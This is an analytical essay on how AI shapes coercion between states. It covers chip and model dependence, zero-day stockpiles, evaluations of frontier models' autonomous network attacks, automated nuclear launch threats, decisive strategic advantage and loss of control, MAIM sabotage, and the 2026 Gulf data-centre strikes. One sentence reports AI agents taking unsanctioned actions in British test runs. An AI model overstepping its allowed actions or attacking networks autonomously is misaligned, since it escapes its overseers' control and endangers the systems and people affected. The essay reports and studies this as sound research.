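*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Chatham House, 2026) sets out four strategies for middle powers. They can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with the US or China, pool their sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. None of these strategies quickly removes their dependence on imported chips.

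A government with a national model has AI that no foreign company can switch off. France has come closest with Mistral, whose latest model outperforms some advanced Chinese models, according to Business Standard. But a country that trains its own models on Nvidia chips depends on foreign hardware instead of foreign models. Installed chips keep working after a sudden cut-off, but the country would fall behind if deliveries stopped for long.

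Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026 that a group of allied democracies might be able to build a frontier model together for about $500 billion over four years. He expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. Europe, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia could together afford $125 billion a year, but that is less than a fifth of what five American companies expect to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. Part of that spending goes to serving customers, so the gap in training budgets would be smaller.

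Leicht estimates that the project would need around 3 million Blackwell-class chips. If each does the work of a little more than two H100s, they would equal about two-fifths of the world total that Stanford HAI counted. Nvidia would like more customers, but the sale would need American approval, and Leicht thinks Washington would be unlikely to help others build a model like Fable outside its control. The developers would also want American coding agents, at least at first. The United States could also apply pressure through unrelated matters, such as tariffs or intelligence for Ukraine. A project meant to protect its members from American coercion would therefore be exposed to it for years before producing anything. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

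An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, advises these countries to bargain with what the United States needs from them, above all chips and chipmaking machines, rather than build frontier models themselves. They would keep supplying both in return for continued access to American AI, and would be ready to sell to China instead if Washington refused. The essay also recommends hosting data centres, investing in AI companies and using so much American AI that its developers would lose heavily by cutting a country off.

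The last recommendation could backfire, because heavy use also makes the country more dependent. Most countries would lose more from a cut-off than an American company that sells to the whole world would.

A threat from the chipmaking countries would be strong. If TSMC or ASML stopped supplying American customers, the United States could not replace either for years, so h would be very high. The United States might also lose little by granting the demand, since American companies want to sell their models abroad. A threat with a small p might then be enough, as in Schelling's account of brinkmanship. The threat would work less well if Washington saw foreign access as a danger to its security, as it did in June 2026, because c would be higher.

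The Netherlands or Taiwan would find it hard to make a threat to supply China credible. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a way to block sales to China. TSMC's largest customers are American, and Taiwan relies on the United States for protection against China. According to Forethought's essay, the idea is far outside what governments will currently discuss. China could restrict rare earths in 2025 without risking its own defence, but most states that control chokepoints in chipmaking would risk theirs if they made a similar threat.

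## Threatening harm with AI-enabled cyber and military force

Threatening to withhold models or chips works only against a state that depends on the supplier, but threatening to shut down a rival's power grid or destroy its air defences doesn't require that dependence. AI could make both attacks cheaper, faster or harder to stop. Hacking is harder to classify as a stock or a process, because its weapons have features of both.

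### Weapons that spoil when shown

Hackers often get into a system through a flaw in its software. A flaw that the software's maker hasn't discovered is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. An intelligence agency can find zero-days and store them for later use. Unlike an army's shells, they can stop working once the other side learns of them, because the maker can release a repair, or patch, that protects everyone who installs it. Other people also discover the same flaws, so the stock shrinks even if the agency never uses it, and the agency has to keep searching to replenish it.

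*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the term "clandestine capabilities" for military techniques that may stop working once an opponent knows about them. A government that keeps such a technique secret preserves it for war, but can't use it to influence an opponent who has never heard of it. If the government announces the capability without giving details, the opponent may suspect a bluff, and if it demonstrates the capability, the opponent may work out a defence. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of the capability.

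Green and Long suggest that a government should ask how unique its capability is and how easily the opponent could counter it. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a way to interfere with Soviet military communications in the early 1980s. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weakness easily, so it made sense for the United States to keep the capability secret. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

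Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states in long peacetime rivalries are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when the opponent may be unable to counter it. A single zero-day is a poor capability to reveal, because the maker of the vulnerable software can often patch it within weeks.

A government can sometimes show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective, but fed them false details about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still saw no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft.

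In *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, Neuman and Poznansky (2016) propose that a coercer privately tell the target's leaders what it wants and reveal a zero-day in one of their systems, without attacking. The target can then patch that flaw, but it has learned what sort of flaws the coercer can find and that the coercer cares enough about the dispute to sacrifice one. Because the message is private, the target can also give in without public embarrassment, which lowers c in the compliance condition, c < (p − q)·h.

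The target can't easily judge the flaws it hasn't seen. Neuman and Poznansky think it can be reasonably sure that they are at least as damaging as the one the coercer gave up. But a state with only two zero-days could give up one and bluff about the rest. Neuman and Poznansky also expect cyber threats to win only lesser concessions, since no country would surrender its sovereignty to prevent a blackout or a train crash.

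### The record before frontier AI

States hacked one another for two decades before AI models were much help with it. In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, Borghard and Lonergan (2017) compared what cyber operations can do with what coercion requires. They concluded that cyber operations have limited coercive value on their own but can add to other kinds of pressure. Passchier (2020) lists the four principles they applied as costs and benefits, credibility, communication and reassurance. (Erica Borghard now publishes as Erica Lonergan, and wrote the 2025 analysis of AI and deterrence.)

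An article in the online magazine War on the Rocks summarises the usual explanations for why cyber coercion fails. Cyber operations rarely do enough damage, their effects are hard to predict, and a state that reveals a cyber weapon to make a threat may render it useless. Borghard and Lonergan, in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, add that a government may have no suitable operation ready when it wants to retaliate. It is also hard for the coercing state to reassure its target, because a target that gives in can't easily check that the intruder has left its networks. But the War on the Rocks article warns against judging cyber operations in isolation, since coercion routinely fails with other tools too.

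The best statistics come from the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen, Ryan Maness and their colleagues compile from public reports of hacking between rival states. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes the second version, which covers 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Only 2.8 percent of them led to a concession, compared with 4.5 percent of the 266 incidents in the previous version. Both figures equal about 12 concessions, so the researchers seem to have added 167 incidents without finding any more concessions.

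The 2.8 percent figure does not measure how often threats succeed, because 61 percent of the incidents were espionage, which is usually meant to go unnoticed. Without those, 12 concessions in about 169 incidents would be 7 percent. On the most generous reading, all 12 followed the roughly 46 "degradation" attacks, the most serious type in the data, and the rate would be 26 percent. *Cyber Compellence* (Jensen, Valeriano and Maness, 2017) gives this reading some support. It covers 2000 to 2014 and finds that the rare concessions usually followed American operations, often ones that degraded the target's systems.

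Even 26 percent would be no better than the usual success rate of American threats, and the United States had many other ways to pressure the same targets. But the dataset can't include threats that succeeded before anyone attacked or concessions that both governments kept secret, which are the successes that Neuman and Poznansky's method would produce.

The attacks were also fairly mild. The researchers rate severity on a scale whose top score, 10, means an attack that directly causes massive loss of life. They scored few incidents 5 or 6 and none higher. The record therefore provides little evidence of how a government would respond to a credible threat of something much worse.

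A destructive attack can also strengthen the target's resolve. Iran attacked Albanian computer systems in 2022 because Albania had hosted a conference of an exiled Iranian opposition group. Albania expelled Iran's diplomats in response and considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause.

### What frontier models add

Neuman and Poznansky note that the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid took months of planning and several teams working together. AI models can now do some of that work. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on isolated expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, but it did not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which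 involves industrial equipment.

A month later the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Published | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | Never finished, 16 of 32 steps on average | Not finished |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts, 22 steps on average | Not finished |
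| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Finished 6 of 10 attempts | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Not finished |

With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and six could be chance. The trend over a longer period is clearer. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, or a nearly sixfold increase each year, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

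The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones. They had no active defenders, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the tests assumed that the attacker already had access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but could not say how it would perform against strong defences. This uncertainty limits the model's value for threatening an air defence network. It may matter less to a coercer that only wants to cause pain, because many small hospitals and water companies have weak defences.

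AI could also change how quickly a state replaces the flaws it uses up. Suppose an agency finds r usable flaws a month and loses a fraction d of its stock each month to patches. The stock settles at r/d, where gains equal losses. If the agency finds one flaw a month and loses 10 percent of its stock, it ends up with 10 flaws and needs a month to replace one it reveals to impress a target. If AI raises the rate to 10 a month and nothing else changes, the stock grows to 100 and the agency can replace a flaw in three days, so revealing one is much less of a sacrifice.

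Revealing a flaw that is easy to replace is a weaker sign of resolve, because the coercer gives up very little. But it can be better evidence of capability, because a target that is shown a new flaw every week has good reason to believe the coercer has more.

Defenders can run the same searches. A software company that finds and patches flaws in its own code removes them from every attacker's stock, and may fix some before any attacker finds them. If this raises the monthly loss in the example from 10 to 50 percent, the attacker's stock falls from 100 flaws to 20. Threats with a deadline also become less dependable, because the chance that a particular flaw still works after three months falls from 73 percent to 12.5 percent.

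Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows the real values of r and d, so it is hard to say which side gains more. The AI Security Institute says defenders using recent models have reported significant advances in finding flaws. After they find a flaw, somebody still has to write the patch, and every user has to install it, which can take years on industrial equipment that operators can't easily switch off. A state that is slow to install patches will stay exposed even if it has access to the best models.

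A published test gives a state another way to show strength without sacrificing a weapon. Foreign governments that read the institute's results learn that a model can break into networks, but not which flaws to patch in their own. This is close to Green and Long's idea of showing the effect while hiding the mechanism, and it requires no deception. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the two models scored within the margin of error of each other on one set of tasks, so the capability isn't unique to one developer. AI hacking therefore meets both of Green and Long's conditions for revealing a capability, and does so better than any single zero-day. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that a state can reveal part of a capability to make rivals spend money on defences against something they only partly understand.

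The institute, a British body, tested American companies' models largely to help governments and businesses prepare, and it made no threats or demands in its reports. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says that leaps in AI are making middle powers anxious about their cybersecurity. This anxiety could make a later threat more believable, but it could also lead those states to improve their defences before anyone threatens them.

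### Autonomy, speed and opacity

Lonergan groups the areas where armed forces are adding AI into intelligence analysis, decision support, weapons such as drones, and cyber operations. She expects several features of AI to affect threats in all these areas. Some of these features make a threat more believable but a promise of restraint less so.

Autonomy can raise p. A drone that evades countermeasures and closes in on its target by itself is harder to stop, so a threat to use it is easier to believe, provided the coercer can show that it has such drones. But autonomy also raises q if commanders have handed over a decision they can't easily take back. Lonergan points out that it is enough for the threatened state to be unsure whether they can take it back. That state has some reason for doubt, since iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AI agents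 took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 British test runs in July 2026.

Speed has a similar effect. AI can help a coercer deliver more harm before the target can respond, but the coercer may then be unable to halt the attack when the target gives in. This is a particular problem for compellence. A coercer can lift a blockade before it has done most of its harm, but an attack that disables a thousand systems in a minute does most of its harm before the target can give in. Speed is less of a problem for deterrence, because the target can avoid the attack by not acting.

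Opacity is less useful to a coercer. Lonergan uses the term for both the difficulty of explaining a model's answers and companies' secrecy about their models and data. Opacity makes AI hard to display as a threat, which lowers p unless the target is frightened of the unknown. It also makes it hard for targets to be confident that the system won't harm them after they comply, which raises q. The researcher Edward Geist has argued that AI may add to the confusion by helping armed forces deceive each other.

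Better information could help with both credibility and assurance. If AI helps a coercer understand more accurately what the target values and intends, the coercer can choose a more suitable threat and is less likely to punish a target that has complied. Lonergan cautions that this depends on reliable algorithms and unbiased data. She also cites the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who expect AI to help most with organisation, planning and logistics, and not to replace human judgement in war.

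She leaves open whether AI will do more for threats of punishment or of denial. Denial has the clear advantage of needing much less of a promise. An air defence system, however autonomous or fast, does no harm to a state that keeps its aircraft at home, as long as the system can tell attacking aircraft from airliners. AI-enabled defences could therefore strengthen deterrence without raising q much, whereas AI-enabled punishment may raise both p and q.

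### An experiment with automated nuclear threats

The most extreme use of autonomy would be to let a computer launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came close with a Cold War system called Dead Hand. Once someone had turned it on, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who made the final choice.

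Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether removing human control over the launch would make a nuclear threat more persuasive. Their British participants read about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In the second, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In some cases Putin kept control of the launch, and in others an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft.

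The researchers ran the experiment three times. They used milder wording after the first round because the original had stressed that a computer would make the final decision. Each member of the public read one of the two explicit threats, while the members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

| Sample | Date | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat | Support for defying the threat |
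|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | September 2023 | 12 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public | February 2024 | Higher with automation | Lower with automation, but not significantly |
| 117 MPs | October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1 against 38.5 percent) | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |

Mentioning nuclear weapons at all had a more consistent effect than automation. In the first round, when Putin made an explicit threat, the share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it rose from 35 to 56 percent. Support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 percent. Explicit threats were also more credible and effective among MPs, though the differences were smaller. But the threats had drawbacks for the coercer too, since they made the public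 more willing to increase military spending and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons.

Schwartz and Horowitz also asked how likely Russia was to launch by mistake even if NATO obeyed, which is q in the compliance condition. In the first round, automation raised this estimate by about 13 percentage points, slightly more than it raised p. Because the difference between p and q hardly changed, the compliance condition predicts no greater willingness to comply. Yet with automation, 20 percent of participants strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 11 percent without it. Among MPs, automation also reduced support for defiance, although it had no significant effect on either probability.

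People apparently don't weigh the two risks as neatly as the formula implies. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and chosen to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that MPs may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters if the threat was unprecedented.

The experiment probably overstates how well such a threat would work, because it told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real coercer would have to prove that it was on. Putin could announce an automatic system while secretly keeping a human in control, and showing NATO the software to prove otherwise would help NATO find weaknesses in it. A state with a zero-day faces the same choice between concealing its capability and revealing it.

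Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their results do "not at all suggest that states should adopt these systems". They warn that automation could make nuclear war more likely, and that governments should prepare for rivals who adopt it anyway to gain leverage. They recall that in September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. An automatic launch system that relied on the same warning would have had no officer to make that judgment.

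One remedy they propose is an international agreement to limit AI in nuclear command. They note that China, France, Britain and the United States have already made such policy commitments, but they do not list Russia, the coercer in their experiment.

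## Would a decisive lead make AI an overwhelming threat?

The targets of the threats examined so far can usually retaliate. China withheld minerals when the United States withheld chips, and a nuclear-armed state could strike back after an attack on its power grid. But some writers expect AI to give one state a lead that no rival could counter. They call this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that the state could impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep doing so.

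The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), using it to mean advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea caught on among American officials after the release of ChatGPT, along with the beliefs that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close and would arrive suddenly.

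As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. AI speeds up AI research, so the leader's gap over its rivals grows.
2. The leader quickly turns that gap into military or economic superiority.
3. Rivals cannot catch up, defend themselves or retaliate in time.
4. Therefore the leader can dictate terms.

Bostrom puts most weight on speed. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly, the first project may finish before any other gets close. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who thinks a lead of months could be decisive, says more about weapons. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, including impenetrable missile defences and hacking that cripples much of an opponent's forces.

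Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, also take this danger seriously. But they expect other states to sabotage a project that comes close to giving one country a decisive lead.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the process, often called an intelligence explosion, behind the first premise. AI does some of the work of AI research, which produces better AI, which then does more of the work.

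By autumn 2026, AI was doing much of this work at the leading companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

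The developers' own results also show how much AI agents still depend on people. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026), Claude agents worked on questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

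The work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 26 percent of the research instantly and the other 74 percent took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because experiments have to wait for chips.

A speed-up in research also has to stay with the leader if it is to keep widening the gap. Suppose the leader's score on Epoch's capability index rises at a rate proportional to the speed of its research, and a speed-up raises that rate from 15 points a year to about 20. If the follower's research doesn't speed up, the gap grows by about 5 points a year. But if the follower gets the same speed-up four months later, the gap grows by less than 2 points and then stops growing. For the leader to keep pulling away, each speed-up has to lead to another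 before the follower gets the first.

The index shows no such breakaway yet. Epoch AI put the frontier's growth at 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, and the rise from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is equivalent to about 16 points a year. This is weak evidence against a later acceleration, because most of the increase in Claude's share of the work came after February and may not have affected finished models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

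A very fast acceleration would also be dangerous for the leading state. Its developers would have less time to check that each new system did what they intended, and if they lost control of a system powerful enough to defeat a rival's armed forces, it could threaten their own country.

### Turning better AI into power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, assumes AGI is possible and examines how it might shift power between the United States and China. It identifies five mechanisms: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control, and political effects at home and abroad. Loss of control could leave the country that built AGI weaker. CNAS concludes that AGI would not "automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because the state would still have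 to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives.

The leading state's armed forces would also have to absorb the technology. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, as saying that AI is no more use to a military that can't assimilate it than a feast is to someone whose "jaw is wired shut".

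In another version of the argument, the leader needs no new weapons. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* examines whether the leader could get a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. The post's first argument depends on superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising.

If one economy follows another's growth path exactly a year behind, the leader is always ahead by one year's growth. Its economy is 3 percent larger when growth is 3 percent a year, and 50 percent larger when growth reaches 50 percent a year, even though the follower is still only one year behind. In the same way, a constant lag in AI becomes a widening gap in capability when progress speeds up.

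Aschenbrenner suggests that growth could reach tens of percent a year. If a country with a quarter of the world's output grew by 30 percent a year and all other countries grew by 3 percent, it would match their combined output in under five years. This assumes that the others get almost none of the new growth in that time, but AI capability has been spreading within months. Factories, mines and power stations also take time to build, even with an unlimited supply of AI engineers.

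RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing. Such a lead would give a coercer more trade to withhold, but its economy would keep growing whatever a rival did. Wealth also wouldn't remove a rival's nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, yet its arsenal is a strong reason not to invade.

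### Could AI expose nuclear forces?

The third premise is therefore hardest to defend when the rival has nuclear weapons. To dictate terms to Russia or China, the leading state would need to destroy their nuclear forces before they could retaliate, or stop their missiles in flight. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could make this possible for the first time in decades. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he explains that the leading state would have to destroy almost all of a rival's missile silos, mobile launchers and missile submarines. He thinks AI-assisted research could make the necessary weapons practical.

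Silos don't move, so an attacker already knows where they are, but mobile launchers and submarines survive by hiding. AI might find them by combining satellite images, radio signals and recordings of underwater sound. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, so that the field makes a century of progress by 2040. Before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines made its first deployment, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level expected at that submarine's retirement. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, but a navy can't replace its submarines every time detection improves.

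Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues the opposite in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), that AI can help the side that is hiding at least as much as the side that is searching. A state could use AI to plan movements that are hard to predict, design convincing decoys, and feed an enemy's sensors signals that the AI interpreting them will misread.

The attacker also has to be nearly perfect. Suppose a rival has 100 launchers with one warhead each, and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If missile defences then stop nine in ten of the surviving warheads, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 10 percent, which is still a large risk of losing a city.

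Deception makes these odds worse for the attacker because failures are unlikely to be independent. One successful trick could protect twenty launchers at once. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the whole strike against the real target, so its leaders would have to trust an untested estimate. Even if Geist is right, a small arsenal with few mobile launchers could become vulnerable. But a lead is decisive only if the attacker is confident of success, so the defender only has to keep success in doubt.

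### Why a leader struggles to promise restraint

If a state did get a decisive lead, it could punish a defiant rival with little harm to itself. In the compliance condition, c < (p − q)·h, p would be close to 1 and h could be the loss of the rival's existence as an independent state. But q could also be high, which would weaken the rival's reason to comply, because a state strong enough to crush a rival that resists could also crush one that gives in. Stalin had reason to fear further demands even when the American nuclear monopoly was far from decisive.

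Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival ("trampling"). They want to stop a frightened adversary from starting a preventive war, not to make American threats more effective, but both aims depend on assurance.

They identify two problems that make the promise hard to believe. In the power shift problem, the promise has to bind a state that will later be far stronger. A penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. In the type shift problem, the state's intentions change. New leaders take office, and even the same leaders may become more aggressive once domination is within reach.

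International relations scholars usually expect a state to prove its sincerity through a costly signal, an action that an insincere state would be unwilling to take. Patell and Guest find that a decisive lead weakens all four standard kinds of costly signal.

| Signal | How it works | Weakness if the leader gains a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The leader makes a public promise and loses its reputation if it breaks it | Its voters may not mind, and other states may be unable to punish it |
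| Sunk costs | The leader pays now, whatever it does later | An aggressive leader would also pay, to avoid a war before it was ready |
| Instalment costs | The leader commits to payments in the future, whatever it does | An aggressive leader would accept these for the same reason |
| Reducible costs | The leader pays now and recovers the cost only if it keeps its promise | The cost would have to outweigh the gains from domination |

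Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising options. For instance, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But it is hard to say how many chips would be enough, and a state with overwhelming power might take them back by force, unless the host noticed the attack in time to destroy them first.

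A more ambitious approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, is to make an attack impossible. American developers might build AI that couldn't design decisive weapons, or that refused to, though nobody yet knows how to make models refuse reliably. Adversaries would need to verify these limits in every known system and be sure that no secret system existed. Even an AI with these limits could help invent something that people then used as a weapon, or help build a successor without them.

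More modest steps are available now, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave, or giving Congress more control over first strikes. Patell and Guest think none would be enough alone, though several together might help. They point out that adversaries won't be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use it against them, so a small increase in confidence might be enough to prevent a war. The promise may also have to hold only until the others catch up.

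Even weak assurance could be enough for coercion if the demand was small. With p at 1, q at 0.9 and survival worth 1,000 to the target, the right-hand side of the condition is 0.1 × 1,000, so the target would accept any demand with c below 100. But c would be very high for a demand to give up its nuclear weapons or its own AI programme, and complying would raise q further by removing the target's remaining protection.

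A rival that expects such a demand has the most reason to act before the lead becomes decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore count preventive war among the main dangers of a race to AGI, particularly if the leader can't commit to restraint. Even a leader that had won the race would not get everything it wanted by force. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* notes that so-called wonder weapons would not remove the limits on turning military strength into political results. Schelling's arresting officer faced the same limit, because he needed the prisoner to cooperate by walking.

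### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that, because a rival has an incentive to act early, states could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

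MAIM has four steps. A state sees that a rival's AI project could soon give the rival a decisive advantage. It concludes that it would be in grave danger whether the rival used the AI against it or lost control of the AI. It can damage the project by anything from secretly spoiling a model's training to bombing the data centre. The rival expects this and doesn't attempt to dominate. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that the major AI powers are already in this position, because sabotage is relatively easy.

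A state that is behind in AI can also coerce the leader by threatening to sabotage its project. As punishment, the threat might fail, because a leader that expected to dominate the world would accept heavy losses to get there. But the threat can also work by denial, because the leader has less to gain from trying if sabotage would make the project fail.

Under MAIM, AI also has something closer to the discrete units of a nuclear arsenal, because although research is a process, it takes place in buildings that an enemy can find and attack. Barnett notes that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. These sites need huge supplies of electricity, and each gigawatt of AI capacity costs at least $50 billion, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

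### The 2026 strikes in the Gulf

Iran provided the first real evidence of what such an attack can do. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services. Drones directly hit two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and one landed near the third, in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

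Amazon divides each region's data centres into separate zones so that the region can survive the loss of one. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and disrupted several large banks. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because it did work for the US military. Amazon declined to comment on that claim.

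More than six months later, over 130 services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored only five at each site, according to the Hindustan Times article. Some customers lost data permanently, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). However, the effects outside the region were limited, and Amazon advised customers to move their work elsewhere.

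These strikes were retaliation in a war, not an attempt to stop an AI project. Iran made a more clearly conditional threat on 3 April, when a military spokesman said in a video that Iran would destroy power and technology sites in the region that had American shareholders if the United States went ahead with attacks on Iranian power plants. IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* reports that the video singled out Stargate UAE, a giant AI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi, and showed a satellite image of it.

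This was a deterrent threat against a separate, visible target, and the March strikes had made it credible. Only evidence from inside the American government could show whether the threat affected the choice of targets. Much of the harm would have fallen on the UAE, which doesn't decide what the United States bombs, so that harm might have mattered less in Washington.

Iran's security chief has since threatened American-owned data centres in the Middle East if the war resumes, according to CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes*. In late November, Iran claimed that attacks on American AI infrastructure could cause an economic crisis worse than that of 1929, according to Stephen N R's *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*. The effects of the March strikes do not support a claim on that scale.

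The attacks have changed plans for data centres. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, cites a Reuters report that the UAE is replacing its single ten-square-mile campus with smaller, fortified sites. OpenAI had still not signed a lease there by September, but Amazon and Microsoft planned to open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year.

The Gulf strikes therefore support part of the case for MAIM. Drones can disable a data centre for months, and AI sites are usually larger and easier to hit than the ones Iran attacked. But a developer with copies of its model elsewhere could resume work at another site with enough chips. An attacker would have to disable much of a country's computing power to hold back its whole AI programme for long, and the UAE's new design would make that harder.

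### Thresholds, detection and escalation

Critics of MAIM object that nobody can say what would justify an attack. A nuclear test is a clear event, but AI research can pass gradually from human to machine control, as Anthropic's figures suggest. CNAS divides the path to AGI into four phases (both states pursue it, one is close, one has it, both have it) but warns that they may blur together. The leading state could therefore advance in small steps, none of which would seem to justify a war.

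Hendrycks and his co-authors are most concerned about fully autonomous AI research, which would at least give states something specific to forbid. Defenders of MAIM can also point out that nuclear deterrence has worked without precise red lines. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because companies could accidentally cross an unclear threshold as they improve their models.

Detection is a related problem. Askanews' *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), an Italian account of the CNAS report, explains that AI is in many ways harder to monitor than a nuclear programme, because chips, data centres, software and skilled staff have civilian uses, so finding them doesn't prove that a secret project exists. Barnett adds that states could hide chips at military sites or spread one training run across many small clusters. As algorithms improve, a dangerous project will also need fewer chips.

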